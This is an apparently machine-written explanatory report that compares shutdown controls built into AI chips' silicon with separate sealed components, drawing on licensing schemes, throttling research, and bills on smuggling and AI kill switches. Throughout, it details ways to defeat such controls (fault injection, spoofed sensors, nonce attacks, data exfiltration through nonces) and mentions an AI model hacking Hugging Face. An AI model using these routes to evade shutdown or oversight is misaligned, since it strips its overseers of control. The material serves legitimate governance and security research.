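# Should an AI chip's shutdown control be built into the chip or added as a separate part?

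## What a shutdown control on an AI chip is, and where it can sit

A shutdown control on an AI chip is a mechanism, in hardware or in code tied to hardware, that stops the chip from working unless an outside party permits it. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a leading model takes thousands of them running together, and only a few companies can make them. For these reasons, some researchers, and recently some members of the US Congress, see the chip as a way to control who uses advanced AI and for what.

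Such controls are still mostly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and places off-switches embedded in the chip among those that are technically plausible but still need research and development. Supporters disagree about where the control belongs. Some would build it into the chip's own silicon, some would run it as code on security hardware that chips already have, and some would attach a separate component to the chip. Opponents think it should not exist at all. The control's position affects how hard it is to remove and whether it can be added to chips already in use.

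### The parts of an accelerator

The die, at the centre, is the single piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. An H100's die holds about 80 billion transistors. They mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers, and move data to wherever the next multiplication happens. The die also carries small general-purpose processors that manage everything else (Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 on each chip). These run firmware, the low-level code that a device's own processors need to function.

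Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the die, inside the same package. They hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while the die works on them. The package sits on a circuit board, the board in a server tray, and the tray in a rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as its example. That rack has 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays. Each compute tray has two boards, and each board has two accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) that sends them instructions, and network cards. Nine switches, in separate trays, connect all 72 accelerators through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link. The network cards connect the rack to other racks. A management controller on a separate network monitors the machine's physical state.

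Data rates fall with distance from the die. On an H100, according to Petrie and Aarne, about 3 terabytes a second pass between the die and memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second towards the wider network. A control that inspects traffic beside the memory therefore has to handle more than twenty times as much data per second as one placed on the way to the network card.

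An AI chip needs several things to work at once before it can compute. Its firmware has to load, which on a chip with secure boot means passing a start-up check that accepts only firmware signed by the maker. The chip also needs electricity and enough cooling to remove its heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200. The clocks that pace its circuits have to run at speed, and so do its caches, the small memories on the die that keep data nearby.

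A simulation shows how much depends on those last parts. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) modelled an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted one resource at a time. A language model works in two phases: it reads the prompt (prefill), then writes its answer piece by piece (decode). Slowing the clock of the die's internal data network to an eighth of its normal rate cut prefill performance by 87%. Making the main shared cache eight times slower to respond cut decode performance by 80% and barely affected prefill. Shrinking that cache to an eighth of its size cut prefill performance and barely affected decode. The A100 dates from 2020 and these figures are simulated, but Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer designs because they depend on memory even more. A control therefore doesn't have to act on the arithmetic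 circuits, since restricting many other parts of the chip can also slow it. But an 80% cut still leaves a chip running at a fifth of its speed, so a control would have to go further to shut it down.

Big jobs also get interrupted for more ordinary reasons. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 H100s, stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Petrie and Aarne quote Meta as attributing 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. A control that misfired, or that disabled only some of a cluster's chips, would therefore be a serious nuisance to the cluster's operator.

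### From the silicon to the mains

A shutdown control is closest to the computation when its circuits are mixed in with the circuits that do the computing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the die. Each block is a small circuit that checks for permission before allowing one essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of a data packet.

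A simpler arrangement keeps the control on the die but puts it in one block that controls the whole chip. Its signals never leave the silicon, so an attacker would still have great trouble altering them. Petrie and Aarne add that the same mask, the template used in manufacturing, prints both the chip and its control, so a thief cannot divert chips from the factory before they have the control. The throttles that Ma and Forzani designed would also sit on the die. They would restrict the cache and the memory ports, and would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible number for a chip of this size.

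A shutdown control in firmware needs no new circuits, because the management processors are already on the die. The chip's maker could send them an update that requires occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. Only the maker, or someone with its help, could install this update, because secure boot rejects code without the right signature.

The control could also sit on a chiplet, a small second die in the same package as the main one. This could be a dedicated part or logic within the memory stacks. Petrie and Aarne like the memory stacks because every leading accelerator needs them and few companies can make them. But today's stacks have little or no programmable logic, so this option depends on memory makers' efforts to add some.

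A control has many more possible locations on the board. It could plug into a spare expansion slot, or replace the management controller or the network card. The management controller sits off the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings. The network card handles the traffic between accelerators in different racks and can inspect it. The strongest version is an interlock, a component on the only data path into the accelerator, so that nothing bypasses it. A network card in an NVL72 tray is not an interlock by itself, since the accelerators also communicate with each other over NVLink and take instructions from the CPU beside them. Cutting off the card would isolate the rack without necessarily stopping it. Designs of this kind usually pair a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and enforces rules on its use, with a secure enclosure, a physical barrier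 that reveals tampering or reacts to it. The enclosure can surround one chip, a tray, a rack or, in the extreme case Petrie and Aarne mention, an entire data centre.

The building's power supply is the control point furthest from the chip. Cutting it stops all work in the building, including work unrelated to AI, and requires no change to any chip. Power readings are a crude guide to when to cut it, because, as Ansari points out, they cannot alone distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Petrie accepts that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method, but worries that commercial and strategic pressures put chips in places where nobody trustworthy has that control.

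"Integral" and "peripheral" name the two ends of this range. In the strict sense, a built-in control is part of the accelerator's die, while a separate control is another component on the package, board, server or network link. Not everyone draws the line there. Petrie and Aarne, for instance, count a part designed into the circuit board as "integrated". They care about whether the manufacturer has to include the control from the start or someone can retrofit it, meaning add it to existing accelerators.

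The two ways of sorting controls mostly agree, because the closer a control is to the computation, the earlier in the design it has to be planned. Firmware is an exception because it runs on the die but can be added years after the chip was made. That explains much of its appeal, but it also means that firmware is no stronger than the security hardware the chip shipped with.

The range leaves out ordinary software because, while software running in a protected part of the processor can produce a trustworthy record of what a chip did, it cannot stop the owner from running other software that keeps no record.

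### Commands and dead man's switches

The most obvious kind of shutdown control listens for an "off" command, so it works only if the command reaches the chip. Someone who has the chip and wants to keep using it can unplug the network cable, or put the machine in a shielded room if the command travels by radio. The sender also may not know where a stolen chip is. Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected.

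A chip with a dead man's switch, by contrast, runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so blocking the messages leads to a shutdown. The name comes from trains, where the brakes come on if the driver stops holding a handle. The permission is a licence, a signed message that allows a limited amount of use. The authoriser, which is the party or group of parties that holds the signing keys, issues the licence.

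Suppose a chip has nearly used up its permission. It generates a random number, say 4182, and its owner sends the number to the authoriser. The authoriser writes a message that includes 4182 and permits one more day's work, then signs it. A digital signature is a number computed from the message and a private key that only the authoriser has. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures. It then confirms that the message contains 4182 and adds another day's work to its permission.

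The random number is a nonce, a number used once, and the scheme depends on it to stop owners from reusing licences. If an owner saved today's licence and presented it again tomorrow, the chip would reject it because it would have drawn a new number. The same licence fails on a second chip, which has its own number. The owner also can't change "day" to "year", because the signature would no longer fit the message. Real nonces are far longer than four digits. With 128 bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 1 in 10^25.

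In Petrie's design the "day's work" is a count of operations. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence, and falls by one with every operation it authorises. When the allowance is at zero, the circuit it controls halts. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, an owner cannot extend it by setting back a clock. A shutdown control can also slow the chip instead of stopping it completely. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes licences after which the chip either throttles or turns off, and Ansari cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence leaves the chip with 1% of its performance.

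None of this needs a permanent connection. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, a chip can check a licence offline, and the owner can renew it whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. A longer licence protects an honest owner against a longer network failure, but it also gives anyone who steals a freshly licensed chip more time to use it, provided they can keep the power on.

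Commands can still be useful. Ma and Forzani's throttle could respond to a signed trigger from a trusted authority, though they acknowledge that an adversary may try to intercept or block that signal. How serious this risk is depends on who the adversary is.

### Who the control has to stop

Disabling stolen or smuggled chips is the use of a shutdown control with the most political momentum. US export rules bar sales of advanced accelerators to China, but they are not very difficult to get round. CNAS describes one case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but exposing one can take investigators years.

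The adversary is whoever ends up with the chips. They have physical possession and time, and they are out of reach of the authorities who want the chips shut down. A command is close to useless against them. Petrie designs against a secret private project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise. He aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so his design could still succeed if the adversary unlocked a handful.

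Existing measures against chip smuggling mostly concern location. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States must use its software to verify the identity and location of the accelerators they rent out. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would also require ways to track where chips are. But finding a chip in the wrong country does not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the act, plans to go further with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

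Enforcing a treaty is much harder, because the adversary is a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI, and they treat well-resourced state actors as the main threat. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a state that cheats in secret from one that openly leaves the treaty. A state cheating in secret has to hide its tampering from inspectors, foreign intelligence services and its own whistleblowers, which limits how many chips it can alter. Once a state has left the treaty, it can openly assign thousands of experts to defeating the control and then use whatever works on all its chips.

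Ansari argues that governance hardware should be held to the standard of showing evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than resisting it absolutely. That seems right for secret cheating, but it does little about a government that no longer minds getting caught. Against such a government, the control has to disable the chip before anyone can bypass it. Unlike smugglers, states may also help design or make the control, which gives them a chance to plant a weakness in it. A government that accepts the control also has to worry that a rival could use it to sabotage that government's computers.

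The remaining job is to halt a dangerous AI system in its operator's own data centre. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, links the bill to an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The bill places this duty on AI developers, not on chipmakers.

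In this case the adversary can be the AI system itself. Ma and Forzani assume a model that can run code on the host computer, rewrite its own programs and interact with the operating system, but cannot alter the circuits on the die. They keep their throttle off every software-visible interface. They also object to making full-chip shutdown the only response, because it stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure.

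An attacker that is a program cannot physically tamper with the hardware, and that changes which positions are good enough for the shutdown control. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to separate from the accelerator than one built into it. This is a serious flaw if a smuggler has the machine on a workbench, but it matters much less against a program. A shutdown command also becomes reasonable, because the operator knows where the chips are and can reach them, as long as the command travels by a route that the program cannot interfere with.

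All of that assumes the operator wants the system to stop. A company with a financial stake in keeping it running may not, and then the people with physical access to the hardware oppose the shutdown. For domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers as covert adversaries, who may cheat if they expect to get away with it. They cite the precedent of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to falsely pass emissions tests.

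## The case for building the switch into the chip itself

People who hold a chip and want it to keep running can open the server, cut connections on the circuit board and swap out parts. A separate control therefore needs protection, usually a secure enclosure, and an attacker who gets through the enclosure has mostly defeated the control. Supporters of a built-in control want one that needs no enclosure. They would put the circuits that check for permission among the circuits that do the computing, so close together that removing the first would wreck the second. *Crypto-fed Computation*, an earlier forum post proposing that AI chips run only on a steady supply of cryptographic keys, made it a design requirement that bypassing the control be "tantamount to remanufacturing" the chip.

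*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed running the licence check as firmware on existing chips, and accepted that this would leave it open to physical attack. An attacker would have to corrupt only one check, whereas Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches repeats the check thousands of times across the die. Defenders of computer systems normally have to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of independent locks reverse this, because an attacker who defeats one of them still has a chip that doesn't work.

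He wants locks that strong because he thinks they could be needed suddenly. His example is a leading lab discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can make bioweapons. Governments would then want to stop chips everywhere, including in places they don't control, and it would be too late to start designing locks.

### Inside a security block

Petrie imagines as many as 10,000 security blocks on one die. Each has its own random number generator, licence checker and counter for the remaining allowance, and none depends on another.

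A block needs a nonce to start. It makes one with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Electrical noise makes the flips slightly irregular, and the block samples them to collect 128 random bits. The ring oscillator that Petrie cites takes about 70 transistors. He suggests mixing the output of several sources so that an attacker who biases one still can't bias the result.

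A small processor on the die collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a separate licence for each nonce, and the processor delivers each licence to the right block. This route doesn't have to be secure, because someone who controls the owner's network, or even the processor itself, can drop or corrupt licences but can't forge one that a block will accept.

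The block then checks the signature with the widely used Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The factory's masks permanently fix the public key in the circuit, in a type of memory called mask ROM. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into each chip after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. Because the public key is not secret, scanning the circuit or recording its power use would not help an attacker forge a licence.

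A valid licence tops up the block's counter. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare such licences to temporary passwords and note that they could count memory transfers instead. When the counter runs out, the block's operation stops. Petrie's smallest example of such an operation is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Once switches like this stop working across the die, data no longer arrives where the program needs it and the results are worthless. The switch and the licence check would sit side by side in the same block, so anyone cutting out the check would risk breaking the switch.

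A loss of power erases the allowance, so after a blackout a data centre would need new licences for every block on every chip before it could resume work.

Petrie also sees the blocks as a base for finer control. Later versions might permit only approved workloads or particular model weights, or sign a record of the computations they allowed. He leaves these features to future work, and they would need much more than a counter.

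### How many blocks an attacker has to beat

Petrie says in his introduction that an attacker would have to defeat every block, but in his description of the design he says a majority. The right number depends on the layout. If the blocks control routes that the whole chip shares, a few that still work could spoil every computation. But if each block controls an adder inside one of the chip's many cores, an attacker who defeated a tenth of the blocks might be able to use a tenth of the cores, and could write software that avoids the rest.

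Petrie anticipates a version of this attack in which the attacker's program uses only paths that no block controls. He would audit the layout to make sure that several blocks sit on every path that carries computation or data. But his drawings are conceptual, so the claim that an attacker must defeat every copy is a requirement for a future layout, and no one can yet check it against a real one.

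Many copies also help only against attacks that someone has to repeat block by block. One such attack is rewiring the chip with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut and reconnect finished circuits. Another is fault injection, in which the attacker uses a jolt of voltage or a laser pulse to make a security check go wrong. Fault injection is unreliable even against one target, and Petrie would have the blocks run their checks at random moments so that a single pulse can't disrupt them all.

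Ansari sees a weakness in the same arrangement because the blocks are spread across the chip, exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie lists a secure enclosure among the extra defences, so "no box" slightly overstates his position. He would welcome an enclosure, but he wants the chip to stay locked even after someone has opened the enclosure.

### Fitting 10,000 blocks on a die

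Nearly all of a block's size comes from the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie estimates that this circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, a figure he takes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (2011). At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would add one two-millionth of the chip's total. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million, or 0.5%.

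This estimate is probably too low. Wenger and Hutter designed their 8,958-gate processor for devices with very little power, and it uses a 163-bit elliptic curve. Breaking a curve of that size takes roughly 2^80 steps, while designers now usually aim for 2^128. DCD-SEMI's *ECDSA sign*, the data sheet of a commercial circuit for curves of 256 to 512 bits, lists between 30,000 and 110,000 gates. With circuits of that size, 10,000 blocks would take between 1.5% and 5.5% of an H100's transistors. A security block doesn't need to create signatures or handle many different curves, as the commercial circuit can, so the actual share should fall towards the lower end of that range or below it. A designer could also settle for 1,000 blocks, which would take a tenth as many transistors. A chipmaker would notice the lost area, but it doesn't look like a reason to reject the design.

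Speed matters even less. Wenger and Hutter's processor needs 285,000 clock cycles for the main step of the calculation, and checking a signature takes about two such steps. At a billion cycles a second, the check would take around half a millisecond, and each licence lasts a day.

Petrie puts the odds that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 1 in 10^25. He gets this by dividing 36 trillion past licences by the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible nonces. The 36 trillion is the product of 10,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years. (His footnote lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but that would give 3.6 trillion.)

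An attacker could try to raise the chance of a match by repeatedly drawing new nonces. If someone held all million chips, had a record of every licence ever issued, and made every block draw a new nonce once a second for a year, the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 30 million. That match would unlock one block. Reusing old licences would be a practical attack only if the random number generator were badly broken.

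Petrie doesn't discuss how much work the same figures imply for the authoriser. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second.

### Blocks built on other assumptions

Ten thousand copies of one circuit all have the same flaws. If someone found a way to forge ECDSA signatures, or a flaw in the logic that checks them, they could unlock every block on every chip. Petrie therefore wants each chip to include several different designs, so that a single discovery wouldn't unlock all the blocks.

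One of his alternatives avoids random numbers, because it is hard to prove that a generator is random. The block makes its nonce from its ID number and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, tiny links that start open and that a high voltage closes permanently. Each licence uses one antifuse, and Petrie estimates that 2,000 would cover daily licences for five years. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, and he warns that an attacker might disable the source. The count would then stop rising, and an old licence would work again. Frequent restarts would also be a problem for honest owners, because every restart needs another licence and the number of antifuses is fixed.

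Another alternative guards against quantum computers, which could one day work out a private key from the public one. The block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key, and the block checks licences with AES-256, a standard cipher that should resist quantum attacks much better. But this puts secrets on the chip. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that an attacker who extracts one key can unlock only one block. The authoriser would then have to guard ten billion keys for a million chips, about 320 gigabytes.

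Petrie estimates that this block, a protected AES circuit, would take up 20 square micrometres in 40-nanometre technology. That can't be right, because that area has room for only a few dozen gates. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) presents an AES circuit that resists attackers who measure its power consumption, and reports a size of about 6,000 gates. That is smaller than the circuit for public-key signatures, so Petrie's conclusion that thousands of these blocks would fit still holds.

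*Crypto-fed Computation* proposes a simpler scheme called "many keys". The maker builds a list of values into the chip, each the output of a hash, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The authoriser keeps the numbers that produce those outputs and releases one to unlock a set amount of computing. The chip hashes that number, finds the result on its list and erases the entry. An attacker who reads the list has no practical way to recover the numbers from it. The drawback is that the list runs out, which limits how much computing each chip can do over its lifetime.

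Petrie's last design uses no cryptography. Technicians load 10,000 random bits into each block while it is still in a trusted facility, and the authoriser keeps a copy. The nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid licence must supply the 50 bits stored there. Every licence therefore reveals a little of the secret to anyone who records it. To slow this, Petrie makes the licences monthly and allows for about 100 of them in five years, which reveal at most 5,000 bits. By then an attacker knows, on average, 25 of any 50 bits and has to guess the other 25, which have 2^25 (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block forces a one-second delay per attempt, trying them all takes about a year and yields one month's allowance.

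The estimate assumes the attacker has to work with a typical nonce. If the block drew a new nonce on request, the attacker could keep drawing until one picked mostly bits that had already leaked. About one nonce in 2,100 would leave 13 or fewer bits to guess, and at one second per step the whole attack would take two or three hours. The block would therefore have to keep the same nonce until a valid licence arrived. An attacker could still get new nonces by restarting the chip, but a restart also resets every other block to zero.

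Mixing the designs helps only if every important path runs through several kinds of block. Otherwise, someone who has broken one kind can use all the paths it controls. But an honest owner needs every kind to work, and so does the authoriser who supplies the licences.

### What the chip's designer would have to accept

A built-in switch requires the cooperation of the company that designs the chip. Petrie points out that designers routinely add circuits from other firms, so adding a security block would be familiar work. But he concedes that the leading designers would have to support it, and *Crypto-fed Computation* expected that persuading even one of them would be very difficult. Nvidia publicly rejects hardware kill switches as single points of failure in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

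The blocks would also complicate the layout, even though they take up little room. Signals have to arrive within one clock cycle, so an extra check on one of the slowest paths could force the whole chip to run more slowly. Petrie would put the blocks on paths with time to spare. But those paths also have to be ones that an attacker can't do without, and he doesn't show how many paths on a real accelerator meet both conditions.

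Faults seem a more serious difficulty than die area, because each block added to make the chip harder to unlock is another part that can fail. A defective block would stop an honest owner from using the chip. Petrie expects designers to manage this risk as they do for other circuits, but if a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to work, and its maker wants to lose no more than 1% of chips to bad blocks, each block can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The designer could relax this requirement by letting the chip run with some blocks out of action, but an attacker would then have that many fewer blocks to defeat.

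Finally, the chip has to send its nonces out. Petrie estimates their total size at about 10 kilobytes, which roughly matches 1,000 blocks at 16 bytes each; with 10,000 blocks it would be 160 kilobytes. He worries about data centres that are deliberately kept off the internet, because a compromised chip could use its nonces to smuggle data out. Nonces are random numbers, and nobody can tell a random number from encrypted data by inspection. A few nonces would be enough to send a password or an encryption key. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day, a cluster of 10,000 compromised chips could send out more than a terabyte in a year, enough for the weights of a large model.

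### What exists so far

Petrie's 2025 paper presents only a design, and its circuit sizes come from other people's work. The closest thing to a working built-in kill switch is in a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani's *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026). Forzani wrote his switch in RTL, the circuit code from which engineers produce a chip, and added it to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far simpler than a commercial accelerator. By testing the circuit code, he verified that the switch accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and toggled correctly. He does not report manufacturing a chip.

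With Forzani's switch, a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte command when it detects a problem, and the chip then stops or slows down. The chip uses a stored secret key to check that the command is genuine and a counter to reject repeats. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at an A100's clock speed. The cryptographic circuit adds less than one part per million to the area of a GPU's die.

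The switch monitors data moving from the chip's cache to its memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the AI model can observe. Forzani hid the message in ordinary-looking sentences so that it would reach the switch unnoticed. A language model represents the meaning of a sentence as a long list of numbers, and he chose sentences whose numbers carried the bytes of the command. Recovering the command therefore takes a full run of a language model. Measuring how predictable the text was could still expose the sentences, and the decoding program left a different trace from normal use of the chip.

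The thesis supports Petrie on size. One part per million of an H100 would be about 80,000 transistors, enough for two of his security blocks. The thesis offers much less evidence about security against people. Forzani built one module with a secret key inside it, and a switch that waits for a command is of little use against smugglers.

Other work at Princeton aims to slow the chip down. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, wrote circuit code that reduces how many shared memory banks (small stores of data beside the processing cores) a GPU can use while it runs. Ma and Forzani later simulated several such throttles on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. Restricting the cache slowed these programs far less than the AI work it targeted, while switching off cores slowed almost everything. That is a good argument for throttling a chip that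 does several jobs at once. But Ma and Forzani assume that no attacker can alter the circuits on the die. Petrie's thousands of blocks would have to guarantee this, and the simulations don't test it.

Companies already offer a different kind of kill switch for AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources AI agents need to operate. Switches embedded in the chip had no working prototype as of April 2026, according to Ansari's rating. Petrie and Peter Drotos have since published a code repository titled *Security Block Architecture*, which Ma and Forzani cite. Its title suggests that the block is being turned into circuit code, as Forzani's switch already has been. No chipmaker is known to have built one in silicon, and until someone does, nobody can test how many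 of the thousands of blocks on a chip a hostile laboratory could defeat.

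## The case for a separate component sealed to the chip

A separate control doesn't have to wait for a chipmaker to redesign its accelerator. Another company, or a group of governments, could design a small security processor, attach it to existing accelerators, and seal the two together so that nobody can separate them without breaking something the chip needs. The joint between the two parts is a weakness that a built-in control doesn't have, but supporters think the advantages justify the effort of protecting it.

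A separate processor that only checks rules can be small, and its designers can publish every detail without revealing the accelerator's design, which is a trade secret. Outsiders can then inspect the processor, and an operator can replace it if they find a flaw. The same part could also serve several makes of chip, because it relies only on the data going in and out of each accelerator. That would matter in a treaty with countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest products. A separate part can also be added to machines that are already running.

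James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switches, also wrote the fullest technical account of the separate approach, with Onni Aarne. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), seals a guarantee processor and the accelerator inside one secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die would give the best security. But they recommend that outside developers start with a part that can be retrofitted, because changing the die takes years and needs the chipmaker's help.

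*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, makes the commercial case for hardware that could prove how a model was trained. It compares AI developers to people selling used cars before the odometer, who couldn't prove how far a car had gone. Such hardware would help honest developers, but the essay predicts that no company will build it soon enough without public money. It proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million.

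That is in line with Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, which they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates total 50 to 90 person-years of work, including 2 to 10 for the enclosure and 12 to 44 for the processor. Most of the rest is for software to determine what a chip is computing. A plain shutdown control could do without nearly all of that software.

### What the guarantee processor does

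The most important rule for shutdown is that the accelerator needs a licence. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence also state the oldest version of the rules that the processor may run. An owner who refuses to install new rules loses use of the chip when the current licence runs out. With three-month licences, the owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

Under this proposal, the guarantee processor would have a trustworthy clock, which would allow simpler licences than those in Petrie's off-switch. A licence could carry an expiry date, and the chip would not have to send out a nonce. Licences could then arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so a compromised chip couldn't use the licensing system to leak secrets. But attackers might target the clock, because turning it back would revive an expired licence. The processor could count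 clock cycles instead, though an owner might then leave chips idle to save licensed cycles for later.

The guarantee processor could also enforce limits that an off-switch can't. Suppose a government wants to halt any training run that passes 10^26 operations. Each processor would log how many operations every accelerator has contributed to the data it holds, and send the log along with the data. If chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back, a single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

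An owner could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it back in as fresh data. Petrie and Aarne would delay large amounts of incoming data unless an auditor vouches for it. A three-month delay at each restart would make a training run of 10^27 operations take more than two years.

Checks like these need a fairly capable processor. Petrie and Aarne want it to match one of the 192 processing cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can redo samples of the accelerator's work and compare the answers. Checking licences takes far less computing power. Designers could start from existing open-source security processors such as OpenTitan, and a cautious designer could fit three processors from different manufacturers and use whichever result at least two of them produce.

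### Where the processor could go

Most of the candidate positions connect to the accelerator through PCIe, the standard link between the parts of a server.

| Host | What it can observe | Main weakness | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | Accelerator memory, read over PCIe | Other parts can falsify what it reads | Data centre operator |
| Server management module | Power use and the state of the board | Sits off the main data path | Server maker or operator |
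| Network card | Traffic to other racks, and memory over PCIe | Misses traffic inside the rack | Card maker and operator |
| Chiplet in the package | Potentially all data entering the die | Has to be in the design from the start | Accelerator designer |
| Memory stack | Model weights and work in progress | Has little or no programmable logic today | Memory maker |

The plug-in card is the easiest to add. An NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, which may not all be in use, and Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly. But the confidential computing mode on its chips, which protects customers' data from the cloud provider, currently blocks these reads. The management module is nearly as convenient, because newer servers carry it on a card that an operator can swap without replacing the board.

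Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card. It handles up to 800 gigabits a second, often has encryption circuits already, and carries the traffic that coordinates a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also identifies fast communication between accelerators as an important point for verification and enforcement. Amazon already puts its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, which shows that a company other than Nvidia can supply the part. But the big cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around their existing cards, and replacing those systems would be expensive.

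A more basic problem with a part off the main data path is that an attacker can feed it false data or remove it. If a management module reads the accelerator's power use from a sensor, an attacker can put a small device on the wire that reports 200 watts while the chip draws 1,000. A plug-in card that reads the accelerator's memory is a little harder to fool, but its request passes through several other components, any of which could return data from an innocent program. The attacker could also pull the card out, since the accelerator doesn't need it to compute.

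An interlock avoids this problem because nothing can bypass it. Feeding it false data doesn't help an attacker, because the chip receives the same data the interlock inspects. If someone removes the interlock, the chip gets no work. However, while a passive monitor can fall behind without slowing anything, an interlock has to keep up with the accelerator and may need replacing when the next generation arrives.

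A network card in an NVL72 can't enforce a shutdown alone, because NVLink traffic doesn't pass through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) likewise says that network taps, which intercept traffic to check how chips are being used, must catch all or almost all communication to be effective.

The closest thing to a working interlock is *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a cloud security system that places a controller between the accelerator and its PCIe connection. The controller examines each packet, blocks unauthorised ones, and decrypts protected data on its way in. The researchers built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and ran language models on five accelerators from Nvidia, Tenstorrent and Enflame. Performance fell by 0.05% to 5.67%, and neither the accelerators nor their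 drivers needed changes.

That is good evidence that one separate part can serve several makes of chip at low cost. A rule that dropped every packet once a licence expired would presumably turn the controller into a shutdown control. But Wang and colleagues built it to keep customers' data private, so they trust the accelerator's firmware and exclude attacks that only stop the system from working. An owner trying to escape a shutdown would instead try to connect the accelerator to a server without the controller, and the performance tests don't measure how hard that would be.

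Other designs put the separate part at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a site with 100,000 accelerators or more. An inspector could later pick a fingerprint and demand the data it was computed from. Passive optical splitters would let the operator see everything the gateway sends to the inspector, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

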